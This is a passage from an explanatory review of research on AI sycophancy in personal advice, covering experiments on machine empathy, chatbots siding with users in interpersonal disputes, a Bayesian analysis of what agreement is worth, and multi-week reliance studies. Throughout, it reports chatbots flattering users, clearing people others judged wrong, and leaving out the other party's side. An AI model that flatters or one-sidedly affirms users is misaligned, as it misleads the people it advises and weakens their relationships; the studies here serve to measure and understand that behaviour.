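Participants rated only replies from the source they had chosen. If they chose the AI mainly in situations where its replies work well, that would explain part of its higher ratings. The human replies all came from strangers, so the experiments do not compare a chatbot with a relative or friend. Still, *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of the recent research, describes the same pattern, in which people rate AI wording higher but continue to prefer humans.

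Rubin's team found that many participants chose to wait for a human reply rather than get an AI reply immediately. Some even chose to wait for a human who would read their story but not reply. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious.

Believing that a machine is listening can also help. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies, with 3,341 participants, of how people react to support after small unpleasant encounters, such as a rude remark. People supported by an AI worried less about being judged than those supported by a human, and this improved their well-being. They also expected little empathy from a machine, so the AI exceeded their expectations more often than a human did, which led them to consider its support more effective.

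This second effect is a reason to be cautious about users' own judgements of how well a chatbot helped them. A high rating may partly reflect surprise, which could fade as people get used to chatbots. Raveendhran and Foulk measured reactions only immediately after the support, so their studies cannot show how long the benefit lasts.

### AI advice and the best Reddit comments

The experiments so far are mostly about comfort. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots' advice with highly ranked comments on 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, the researchers collected the top-voted comment, another highly ranked comment, and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5.

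The 161 raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, counselling and human resources, and were not told who had written each reply. They ranked both models' replies above both human comments, and the gap widened when they considered which advice would help most over several months. GPT-4o did slightly better than the newer GPT-5 on most qualities, though raters found GPT-5 a little less focused on pleasing the reader. Raters often recognised the AI replies but still preferred them.

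A second study, with 49 raters and 25 of the posts, suggests that presentation explains some of the difference. Raters ranked AI-edited versions of the top Reddit comments best overall, ahead of edited versions of GPT-4o's replies. The editing increased the comments' average length from 113 words to 317. Another set of edits, based on the raters' earlier suggestions, left the comments at about 120 words, and raters ranked these last. Raters may therefore have rewarded length and thoroughness as well as better ideas.

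Nobody in either study acted on the advice, so the rankings are predictions of what would help. The choice of forum also matters, because someone who cannot keep to a morning routine usually isn't in a dispute with another person whose side is missing, and wants the same outcome as the adviser. A chatbot may well give good advice about routines and still judge the woman's quarrel unfairly.

### Is machine empathy a pretence?

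Some critics object to machine empathy even when readers rate it highly. The sociologist Sherry Turkle regards it as a pretence, and Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argued in 2022 that AI cannot, in principle, replace human empathy in healthcare. On this view, "I'm sorry you're going through this" comforts people because it means that someone is sorry, so if no one is, the comfort is based on something false.

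Inzlicht and colleagues ask what an AI's expressions of empathy do for the recipient, leaving aside whether an AI could feel empathy. They compare chatbots to fictional characters, who can move viewers even though the viewers know they are not real. Studies by Wenger and colleagues give this comparison some support, since participants knew which replies came from an AI and still felt more heard by them. But the comparison works better for comfort than for advice, because few viewers ask a fictional character what to do in their own lives.

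Perry (2023) raised another objection in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, arguing that an AI gives up nothing to respond and so cannot show recipients that they are uniquely important to anyone. A friend who listens gives up time to do so. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), she added that human empathy also leads people to expect closeness and commitment in the future. A friend who takes a quarrel seriously now will probably be there to talk later.

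The evidence on effort poses a problem for both sides. Wenger and colleagues found that people felt more cared for when a reply seemed to have taken more effort, as Perry's argument predicts. But in all four studies, participants rated the AI's effort higher than the humans'. They may have been rating how much effort a person would have needed to write such a reply. If they believed that the AI had worked hard, their comfort depended partly on a mistake, which supports the critics' charge of pretence.

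Defenders of empathic AI can answer that people tire of listening, avoid strangers' troubles and sympathise more readily with their own group. In informal tests, Inzlicht and colleagues found none of these tendencies in ChatGPT, and they reported that it did not unfairly favour the people it sympathised with. That last observation now looks too optimistic, because the models tested by Cheng and colleagues often sided with users whom others had judged to be in the wrong.

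Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledged the related danger that unconditional empathy could distort moral judgement, for example by validating someone's wish to exploit people close to them. They also worried that people used to a tireless listener might find human friends disappointing, and that people who leave empathy to machines might lose some of their own capacity for it. Researchers cannot test these predictions about long-term use with ratings of single replies.

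The experiments are good evidence for the defenders' narrower claim that machine-written sympathy can make people feel heard. They do not show that it replaces what a friend offers, and people's willingness to wait for a human suggests that many want more than well-chosen words.

### People with nobody else to ask

Some people have no sympathetic friend to compare a chatbot with. In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report a survey of 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for questions on relationships, mental health, and gender or sexual health. Several LGBTQ+ participants said they had asked a chatbot because they had no one else to ask. One had not yet told anyone about their sexuality. Another lived in a rural, religious area and expected a chatbot to be less prejudiced than the people around her.

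Money mattered too. One participant explained the choice as "free, full stop, I'd rather an actual therapist in all cases". Another, who had been suicidal, said the AI had suggested many ways to seek help. For these people, a chatbot that is worse than a good therapist may still be much better than nothing.

Their accounts also complicate the criticism that chatbots are too agreeable. A transgender participant turned to a chatbot for affirmation that was hard to find elsewhere, even within the LGBTQ community. Telling them that there is nothing wrong with being transgender is not sycophancy, because the facts support it. But the same readiness to affirm becomes a problem when the user asks about a plan or a dispute. Other participants saw this risk, and one called chatbots "too pro-me".

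The people who most need a private listener may also be harmed most if their chats leak. One transgender man said he kept his identity out of his chats because he feared leaving a record that the government might use.

Across 15 situations, LGBTQ+ participants were on average 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot, although the comparison group had only 13 people and the true difference could be close to zero. Of the 60 LGBTQ+ participants, 36 felt positive about using chatbots and 12 felt negative. Only a third of transgender participants felt positive, compared with 73% of the other LGBTQ+ participants. Hobbs and colleagues recruited everyone through an online platform for paid surveys and relied on participants' own reports of their use. The survey therefore explains why some people turn to chatbots, but cannot show how common these reasons are or whether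 the advice helped.

### Why feeling understood is not evidence

Relief at feeling understood is a real benefit, even if the listener is a machine, but it is not evidence that the advice is sound. It would be evidence only if people were more likely to feel understood when the advice was sound than when it wasn't. Suppose the woman's brother was late because he had been sitting with a sick friend. The chatbot, not knowing this, would have described her anger just as accurately, and she would have felt just as well understood, but its verdict would have been unfair.

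Warmly worded answers may even be worse, since Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to be warm made them less accurate. The woman can check the sentence about her anger against her own feelings, but to check the verdict she would have to ask her brother why he was late.

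## Why a reflected opinion is taken for objective advice

If the woman from the birthday dinner asks nobody else, the chatbot's reply is the only outside opinion she has. Its agreement is evidence that she was right only if the chatbot would have been less likely to agree had she been wrong. In experiments, people trust chatbots that side with them and tend to follow their judgment, although it is still unclear how much the agreement itself changes people's minds.

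### What agreement is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes it possible to calculate what agreement is worth. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after agreement = odds before × P(adviser agrees if you were right) / P(adviser agrees if you were wrong)

Suppose the woman starts out 50% confident that she was right, which is even odds. If a friend affirms 80% of people who are in the right and 20% of those in the wrong, the friend's agreement multiplies her odds by 80/20, or 4. Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to 80% confidence. If a chatbot affirms 90% of people in the right and 51% of those in the wrong, its agreement multiplies her odds by only 90/51, or about 1.76, which should leave her about 64% confident.

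| Adviser | Affirms people in the right | Affirms people in the wrong | Her confidence if the adviser agrees | Her confidence if the adviser objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning friend | 80% (assumed) | 20% (assumed) | 80% | 20% |
| Chatbot | 90% (assumed) | 51% (Reddit test) | 64% | 17% |
| Adviser who always agrees | 100% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | 50% | never happens |

The starting point of 50% is also an assumption. The only measured figure is the 51%, the average rate at which the models tested by Cheng and colleagues cleared Reddit posters whom the forum had blamed. If the woman assumes the chatbot is as discerning as her friend, she will be 80% sure she was right when its reply justifies only 64%, which is over-reliance even if she was right. But an objection from the chatbot is slightly stronger evidence than one from the friend, because the chatbot rarely objects to people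 who are in the right.

The 51% is only a rough guide to any one chatbot, because the rate varied from 18% to 79% between models. With the other assumptions unchanged, she should be 83% confident if the model at 18% agrees with her, but only 53% confident if the model at 79% does, which is hardly more than before she asked. Users normally don't know which kind of model they are talking to.

Having the other party tell the story is a more direct way to find out whether a chatbot would have disagreed. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, this way on 1,591 conflicts, each written once from each side. Without special instructions, the model told both narrators that they were not at fault in 25% of the conflicts. The share was 19% when the researchers told it to judge claims on their merits, and 63% when they told it to put agreement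 first. Sometimes neither party is to blame, but when a chatbot clears both, the user usually learns little from its verdict about who was right.

### How an echo builds confidence

People rarely stop after one reply. They explain further, ask again and collect more reasons, each of which may feel like new evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how this affects someone who applies Bayes' rule perfectly but does not know the chatbot is echoing them.

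In one model, a person mentions a hypothesis to a chatbot and gets back an example or a consideration. A sycophantic chatbot draws this from what one would expect to see if the hypothesis were true, whereas an unbiased one would draw it from the facts, whatever the person had mentioned. Either way, the person treats the response as a fact about the world.

In an invented example, 100 people have each had a quarrel and are 50% confident that they were right, although all of them were wrong. Half suggest to a chatbot that they were right, and the other half suggest that they were wrong. The chatbot replies with a consideration that fits the person's suggestion 80% of the time. People believe that this consideration comes from the facts, so those who receive a favourable one become 80% confident that they were right, and those who receive an unfavourable one become 20% confident.

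Of the 50 who suggested that they were right, 40 get a favourable consideration, as do 10 of the other 50. Half of the group ends up 80% confident that they were right and the other half 20% confident, so the average is still 50%. Everyone has become more certain about whether they were right, but the group is no closer to the truth. If the considerations had been based on the facts, only 20 of the 100 would have received a favourable one, and the average would have fallen to 32%.

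Batista and Griffiths prove the general result:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Here h is a hypothesis, d₀ is what the person knew at the start, and d₁ is what the chatbot supplied. E is the average over the hypotheses people mention and the replies they get. If one person keeps raising the same hypothesis, their confidence in it rises towards certainty. The result requires only that the user mistakes a repetition of their own opinion for independent evidence, so it can occur without vanity or wishful thinking.

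The researchers tested this with 557 people and a number puzzle adapted from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people first guess a narrower rule, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 their guess and rated their confidence. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them another sequence.

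| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers, ignoring the guess | 29.5% |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| No instruction on sequences, but told to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% |
| No instruction on sequences or praise | 5.9% |

Someone who guesses "increases by two" and then sees 8-10-12 learns nothing, because the sequence fits both the guess and the true rule. The sequence 2-8-14 would have ruled the guess out. With no special instructions, GPT-5.1 did about as badly as the version instructed to confirm guesses, and raised participants' confidence by a similar amount.

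Some of the differences are less certain than the table suggests. The gap between confirming and contradicting the guess could be due to chance. The large gap between ordinary GPT-5.1 and random sequences is unlikely to be, but more participants failed to finish in the random-sequence group than in the others, which could have affected its result.

The chatbot in the puzzle knew the rule and could have given better examples, but in the quarrel over the birthday dinner it has only the woman's account. If she says that her brother never takes the family seriously, five paragraphs elaborating on her theory contain no more information about him than her message did.

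### Three experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments (studies 2a, 2b and 3) with 2,405 US participants to test how affirmation affects people in a dispute.

In studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole. In each, the forum had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. In one dispute, a husband tells his parents at his brother's Christmas gathering that his wife is six weeks pregnant. The brother's wife, who miscarried three weeks earlier, cries when she finds out. Half the participants read GPT-4o's original reply, which in this case assures the husband that he handled things "as cautiously as possible". The others read a reply in a similar style that followed the forum's reasoning and criticised his "lack of consideration".

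Study 2a, with 804 participants, also varied the tone. Some replies sounded like a close friend and began with "Hey there", while others were plain. Study 2b, with 801 participants, used only the plain replies. Some participants were told that another person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI wrote all of them.

The 800 participants in study 3 discussed a real conflict from their past. The researchers looked for minor, ambiguous disputes, such as going to an ex's art show without telling one's partner. Each participant exchanged eight messages with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to regard them as the opposite. Both versions were polite and acknowledged the user's feelings.

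Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they thought they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table compares those who received affirmation with those who received criticism.

| Study | Dispute | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | Imagined | +2.04 points (62% higher) | −1.45 points (28% lower) |
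| 2b | Imagined | +1.53 points (43% higher) | −1.03 points (21% lower) |
| 3 | Their own | +1.04 points (25% higher) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, probably because people knew more about them and had already formed a view. But even a one-point difference is hard to justify in study 3. The researchers assigned the chatbots' verdicts at random, so a verdict was no evidence of who had been right and should not have changed participants' judgement of that. The chatbots could still have raised a consideration that a participant had overlooked, but it would have favoured the right side only by chance.

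Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although nobody sent the messages. There was no follow-up to see whether anyone in study 3 later apologised to the real person.

Participants also rated the quality of replies that took their side 9% to 15% higher. In studies 2a and 3, they rated affirming chatbots 6% to 8% higher for capability and 6% to 9% higher for integrity, and were 13% more inclined to use them again for similar questions. People who choose an adviser by how satisfied they feel will therefore tend to choose one that agrees with them.

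### Tone and labels

A friendly reply did not differ significantly from a plain one in its effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. This complicates the worry that warmth makes a chatbot's verdict persuasive. Experiments by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher indicate that training a chatbot to be warm can make it agree more often. Once it agrees, though, a warm tone may add little to its influence.

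Tone did affect how participants saw the adviser. In study 2a, when replies were plain, participants trusted the adviser's integrity more if it sided with the user than if it criticised them. With the friendly tone, this difference almost disappeared. Participants may have found agreement less sincere when it came with "I'm here for you".

The AI label had a similarly limited effect. Participants in study 2b rated replies lower for quality and trustworthiness when they believed an AI had written them, as in the earlier studies of labelled empathy. But the verdict changed their view of the dispute just as much. So people can say they trust a source less and still follow it, which is a problem for rules that rely on disclosing that a reply comes from a machine.

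### Did people think the chatbots were objective?

Stanford's announcement of the study says that participants reported both kinds of AI to be objective at the same rate, and concludes that users could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable. The evidence in the preprint is weaker than the equal objectivity ratings this wording seems to describe.

After reading or chatting, participants wrote a few sentences about their impression of the AI. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o search these for remarks that the AI was objective, fair or unbiased. It found such remarks in 7% of the texts about the affirming AI and 8% of those about the critical one, not a significant difference. The other 92% or more did not mention the matter, so those participants may have thought the AI fair, thought it biased or never considered the question. The researchers call this a limited, exploratory analysis.

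The critical chatbot in study 3 was no more objective than the affirming one, since it condemned users whatever they had done. Equal rates would therefore be expected whether participants could detect both kinds of bias or neither. Participants' remarks are more informative than the rates. One participant praised the AI for "helpful guidance free from bias", although it had been instructed in advance which verdict to give.

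Study 2b provides better evidence because it measured perceived objectivity, or how impartial users believed the adviser to be. Affirmed and criticised participants differed more in how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends when they considered the adviser more objective. This fits the calculation with Bayes' rule, in which someone who takes the adviser for a discerning friend should shift their opinion more than someone who suspects that it agrees with everybody.

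However, the researchers did not control how objective an adviser seemed to each participant. Participants who found the reply convincing for other reasons might have called it objective because of that. To show that perceived objectivity causes the greater influence, a study would need to vary it deliberately, for instance by telling only some participants how often the adviser sides with people who are in the wrong.

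### Why agreement can pass for impartiality

The expectation that machines are impartial is a common explanation, but it does not seem to be the main cause. A computer has nothing to gain from either side of a quarrel, and Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which people regarded machines as more objective and authoritative than humans. If this belief were the main cause, the AI label in study 2b should have increased the influence of the replies, but it did not. In study 2a, participants with a more positive attitude to AI were more easily persuaded that they were right, but this result did not recur when people discussed their own conflicts.

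The belief may still play a part. The human in study 2b was just "another person", who also had no stake in the quarrel, so participants may have considered both sources impartial. A fairer test would compare a chatbot with the user's best friend, whom most people would suspect of taking the user's side.

People may also judge an adviser's fairness by whether it agrees with them. In three experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 3,285 participants discussed political topics with chatbots. They viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased. To someone who believes their opinion simply reflects the facts, an adviser who shares it appears to be reporting the facts, and one who disputes it appears to have an agenda.

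Naveed and Fain found a similar pattern in trust. Their 200 participants discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants rated their trust in the version told to put accuracy before agreement at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the model without special instructions. They also rated it significantly lower for respect and satisfaction than every other version. It was also told to be respectful, but people may have disliked how it disagreed as well as the disagreement itself.

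#### Neutral wording

Chatbots also tend to express approval in detached language. According to Stanford, they rarely said outright that users were right. In one scenario, a user had pretended to a girlfriend to be unemployed for two years. The model answered, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. This sounds like it comes from someone who has considered both sides, but it excuses the deception without mentioning what the girlfriend might think of it.

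An experiment by Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated this kind of agreement from flattery. They had 224 participants discuss driverless cars with one of four chatbots based on GPT-4o. Two of the chatbots changed their position to match the participant's, and two continued to give arguments on both sides. One of each pair paid compliments, while the other kept a neutral tone. Participants then rated the chatbot's authenticity, for example whether it seemed to be pretending in order to please them. The scores are out of 7:

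| Tone | Adopts the user's position | Keeps giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

When a chatbot complimented users, its agreement seemed insincere. Without compliments, a chatbot that changed its position to match the user's seemed more authentic than one that stayed balanced, so participants trusted it more. One man who had talked to the neutral, agreeing chatbot wrote, "I think I was making good points," and did not think it agreed because of its programming.

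The differences are less than half a point, and a chatbot can seem sincere without seeming objective. But the pattern matches study 2a, in which a friendly tone cancelled most of the trust that affirmation had added. In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun says that people often recognise excessive flattery, but a neutral tone makes this form of influence "much harder to detect". A developer who removes a chatbot's compliments but leaves its agreement with users could therefore make it more misleading.

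#### The missing side

A reply can also mislead by what it leaves out. In study 3, the affirming chatbot raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages, and the critical one much more often. This difference is partly due to the chatbots' instructions, since it is hard to condemn someone's behaviour without mentioning whom it hurt. Cheng and colleagues suggest that affirmation reduces users' wish to make amends by keeping their attention on themselves, but they did not test this separately.

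Rathje and colleagues' results also support the idea. In their experiments, the one-sided selection of facts accounted for sycophantic chatbots' effect on how extreme and certain people's opinions became, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. The role of fact selection would also explain why tone made no difference to judgements in study 2a, if the friendly and plain versions gave the same reasons in different words.

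Of the explanations considered here, the missing side of the story has the best evidence, although that evidence comes from politics. It is also hard for a user to notice that a side is missing. The woman can check every sentence of the chatbot's reply about her brother and find each one reasonable, since she had planned the dinner for weeks and lateness can be disrespectful. She can still easily miss that the chatbot never asked why he was late.

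### Users who notice

Some people do notice when chatbots flatter them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Many users recognised stock praise such as "Perfect" or "Excellent" at the start of a reply. Others noticed that ChatGPT reversed its answer when they rephrased a question.

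Some users ran their own tests. One proposed deliberately bad start-up ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Others submitted writing whose quality they already knew, compared the answer with those from other chatbots, search engines or books, or pretended to be someone else. Pretending to be someone else is close to Naveed and Fain's test with two narrators, although the woman would have to invent her brother's reason for being late.

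The posts cannot show how common such vigilance is. Noshin and colleagues searched for words associated with flattery and agreement, so they found people who had already noticed such behavior. Members of a ChatGPT forum probably also know more about chatbots than most users. Most of the methods require a known answer or another source, which someone asking about a private quarrel usually lacks.

Sun and Wang found scepticism in a less selective group. Of the participants who talked to the chatbot that complimented and agreed with them, 26 expressed doubts about it in written comments, and one compared it to a "yes man" whom people tend not to take seriously. Comparing several chatbots may also help. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people try three styles, those who preferred the challenging one were more likely than those who preferred the sycophantic one to say that it gave the most objective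 advice.

Users can notice flattery without correcting for it, however. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of the Stanford study, says users know that models flatter them but do not realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. Study 2b supports this distinction, since participants who trusted the AI less were still influenced as much. To correct for sycophancy, users would have to lower their confidence in the verdict as well as their opinion of the chatbot.

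### Compared with what?

The most serious gap in the three experiments is the lack of a neutral condition. Every participant received either affirmation or criticism. The published percentages imply that participants in study 3 rated themselves at about 5.2 out of 7 after the affirming chatbot and about 4.2 after the critical one. If they would have rated themselves at 4.2 without advice, affirmation produced the whole difference. If they would have rated themselves at 5.2, the affirming chatbot changed nothing, and the critical one made them doubt themselves.

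Cheng and colleagues found that people often read supposedly neutral replies as quiet approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to construct. A neutral reply might therefore have much the same effect as an affirming one.

Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral chatbot in a preregistered study of 1,099 people, which they report briefly alongside their main experiments. To build it, they had GPT-4o write a reply without telling it which side to take, then used a second pass to remove any remaining validating language. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. In the team's three-week study, users of the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than users of a challenging one, but not significantly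 more certain than users of the neutral one.

Naveed and Fain found a similar pattern in discussions of policy. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, and their confidence rose slightly on average. Neither result differed significantly between the four versions of the model. But confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 4% with the ordinary version. This difference is uncertain because it weakened when the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

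These results would fit together if agreement mostly left people's views unchanged, while criticism made them reconsider. Most people who describe a quarrel to a chatbot probably already believe they were largely in the right. An affirming or neutral reply would then leave them at 5.2, and only a critical one would bring them down to 4.2. Sycophancy would still harm people who were wrong and had asked for an honest opinion, because it would fail to correct them.

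Rathje and colleagues' experiments fit this account less easily, because their sycophantic chatbots made people's political opinions more extreme and more certain. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* notes that the study also included a chatbot without special instructions, so the sycophantic chatbots were not compared only with one that challenged people. Political arguments may work differently, since a chatbot can tell users facts about gun control that they did not know, but it has no new facts about a family dinner. Agreement might also have more effect on people who are unsure. The woman was already thinking of apologising before she asked, so she had further to move than someone who arrived convinced.

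The studies also differed in what they measured. Cheng and colleagues asked people about their own conduct, while the 1,099-person study asked how much they blamed the other person and how well they understood that person's perspective. The woman might become surer that she was entitled to speak up, yet blame her brother no more than before. The second study could therefore have missed the effect that Cheng and colleagues found.

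An experiment could settle much of this by asking people the same questions about a real conflict before and after they talked to a chatbot. The questions would cover their own conduct, the other person's blame and their plans to make amends. The experiment would compare an affirming chatbot, a critical one, a neutral one, one that gave no verdict but asked what the other person might say, and a group that waited instead of talking to a chatbot. If people were as sure of themselves after talking to the neutral chatbot as after talking to the affirming one, removing approval from the replies would do little to help someone who was wrong.

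## How often people follow the advice, and what repeated use does

In a large British trial, three-quarters of the people who took a personal problem to a chatbot later said they had followed its advice. The trial tested a single conversation, so it did not measure the effects of daily use. Experiments lasting five days to four weeks suggest that regular users come to think more highly of the chatbot as an adviser and may become slightly less satisfied with the people around them.

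### One conversation with GPT-4o

In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants first chose health, careers or relationships as their subject and answered 16 questions to help them settle on a specific problem. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine versions of the conversation. Eight versions dealt with the participant's problem and varied in whether the model was told to emphasise safety, whether it was told to recommend concrete steps, and whether it was given the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, the control, participants talked about a hobby or interest.

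Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem with GPT-4o said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had talked with it about hobbies and also received suggestions. The two groups discussed different subjects, so the gap of 16 percentage points may arise because people with a problem have more reason to act. No group discussed the same problems with a friend, so the trial cannot show whether people follow a chatbot's advice more readily than a person's.

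Some participants may have said yes to please the researchers or because they misremembered. This would probably raise both percentages, so it affects the gap between them less than the 75.6% itself. That figure also doesn't show how much of the advice each person followed, since a 20-minute conversation can contain many suggestions.

Giving the model information about the user (personalisation) was the only one of the three settings that reliably changed how many people followed its advice, raising the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues think advice tailored to someone's situation may be easier to carry out. They expect a larger effect from commercial chatbots that remember months of conversations, but they did not test this.

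Younger participants, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice, and people followed surprising advice more often than predictable advice. An overall score for the model's sycophancy did not predict whether people followed the advice. In an exploratory analysis, flattery was associated with following the advice more often, but the researchers had not varied flattery, and people already keen to act may have drawn more praise from the model.

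#### Serious problems

People were most likely to follow advice on moderately severe problems. Even when the problem was very severe, 62% said they had followed it. The researchers had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each recommended action, based on how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse it was. The stakes made no reliable difference to whether people followed the advice, and more than 60% of participants followed advice with high or very high stakes.

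Luettgau and colleagues find it worrying that people followed high-stakes advice as often as low-stakes advice. Someone who tries a new breakfast because a chatbot suggested it loses little if the advice is bad, but someone who resigns from a job may lose a great deal, and so should want better evidence first. But the trial found no sign that harmful advice was more common when the problem was severe or the stakes were high. People who followed high-stakes advice just as often were therefore not following worse advice, and those with serious problems may also have had more to lose by doing nothing. Knowing whether people checked the advice with anyone before acting would help to decide whether their behavior was worrying.

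### Why following advice is not the same as over-reliance

The 75.6% includes sound reliance as well as any over-reliance, because people counted as following the advice whether or not it was fair. The woman from the birthday dinner, for example, would have counted if she had taken part in the trial and waited for her brother's call.

The trial was poorly suited to measuring over-reliance because a filter protected participants by replacing the rare replies it classed as harmful. The researchers therefore could not see how many people would have followed the worst advice. A high rate of following safe and sensible advice would be a good result.

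The low rate of harmful replies also gives little information about advice that is merely one-sided. Experts found even harm hard to judge. The professionals who graded sample replies agreed only slightly to fairly, scoring between 0.11 and 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Before training its automatic grader, the team excluded the least consistent graders and the replies with the most disagreement.

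#### Did the advice help?

Participants who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had discussed a hobby, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about the problem. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared and both groups were roughly back at their original level of well-being. By then, 6% to 8% of participants in each condition had developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, with no reliable difference between the personal-advice and hobby groups.

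People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but the same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies. This suggests that people who are ready to make changes also tend to feel better. Participants given personalised advice had slightly higher well-being at follow-up than those given general advice, but not higher than the hobby group.

The advice may still have helped someone rewrite a CV or book a medical appointment, even if their answers to a general questionnaire didn't change within three weeks. The trial also had no group that went without a conversation, so it shows only that discussing a problem with GPT-4o did no more for well-being than chatting with it about a hobby.

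### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues tested what happens when people return to a chatbot that sides with them. In their first study, people said they wanted emotional support from someone close more than from an AI. In the second, 391 participants discussed a situation of their own with either a sycophantic or a neutral version of GPT-4o. Participants rated the sycophantic version 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognising their strengths, but no better for practical information. The sycophantic version therefore provided more of the support that people mainly want from those close to them.

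In the third study, 592 people had a similar conversation and then imagined discussing the same situation with a friend, relative or partner. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (0.26). A chatbot's agreement could therefore discourage people from talking to someone who might correct what the chatbot said, although the study did not check whether participants later spoke to anyone.

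The fourth study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Some had no assigned chatbot, and the others held 12 conversations with one that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. The topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, were chosen to make agreement risky. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations.

At the end of one such study, users of the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap in favour of friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) than among users of the neutral chatbot. The paper's abstract says that users "became" nearly as likely to ask the AI over three weeks, but the difference between the two groups appeared early and then persisted. The study is therefore better evidence of a quick shift than of a growing one.

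Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their interactions with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot. They spent as much time with others as before and felt no less understood by them. However, they felt only 0.13 points better understood by people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.56 points for users of the neutral one. A statistical analysis suggests that this smaller difference explains part of the lower satisfaction. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the drop in satisfaction itself, because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random but could not assign how understood people felt.

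The study also offers some evidence that sycophancy increases reliance. After their conversations, users of the sycophantic chatbot expressed stronger intentions to act on its advice than users of the other two versions. In the British trial, such intentions were a good predictor of what people later said they had done. An analysis of the advice also found that the sycophantic chatbot's was more self-focused and less considerate of other people.

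#### Which chatbot people choose

In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles, unlabeled and in random order, then chose the one they would most like to continue talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

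Each conversation had only three turns, so the result measures first impressions. It still casts doubt on the idea that developers can solve sycophancy by offering a choice of personalities, because more than half of these users would have chosen the agreeable one. A single agreeable default would also suit many people badly, since nearly half would not have chosen it.

### Five days of relationship advice

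The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues tested whether people rely more on a chatbot that has information about them. Its 992 participants discussed an assigned relationship topic, such as setting boundaries, for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot started afresh each day, a second group's received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

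#### The paperclip test

In the study's test of over-reliance, participants had to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip. A window labelled as an AI assistant showed them 20 suggestions prepared in advance. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten were meant to be impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread or extending a wifi signal. The researchers promised 10 cents for each plausible use and another $2 if all 20 were plausible, but they paid everyone the full $4.

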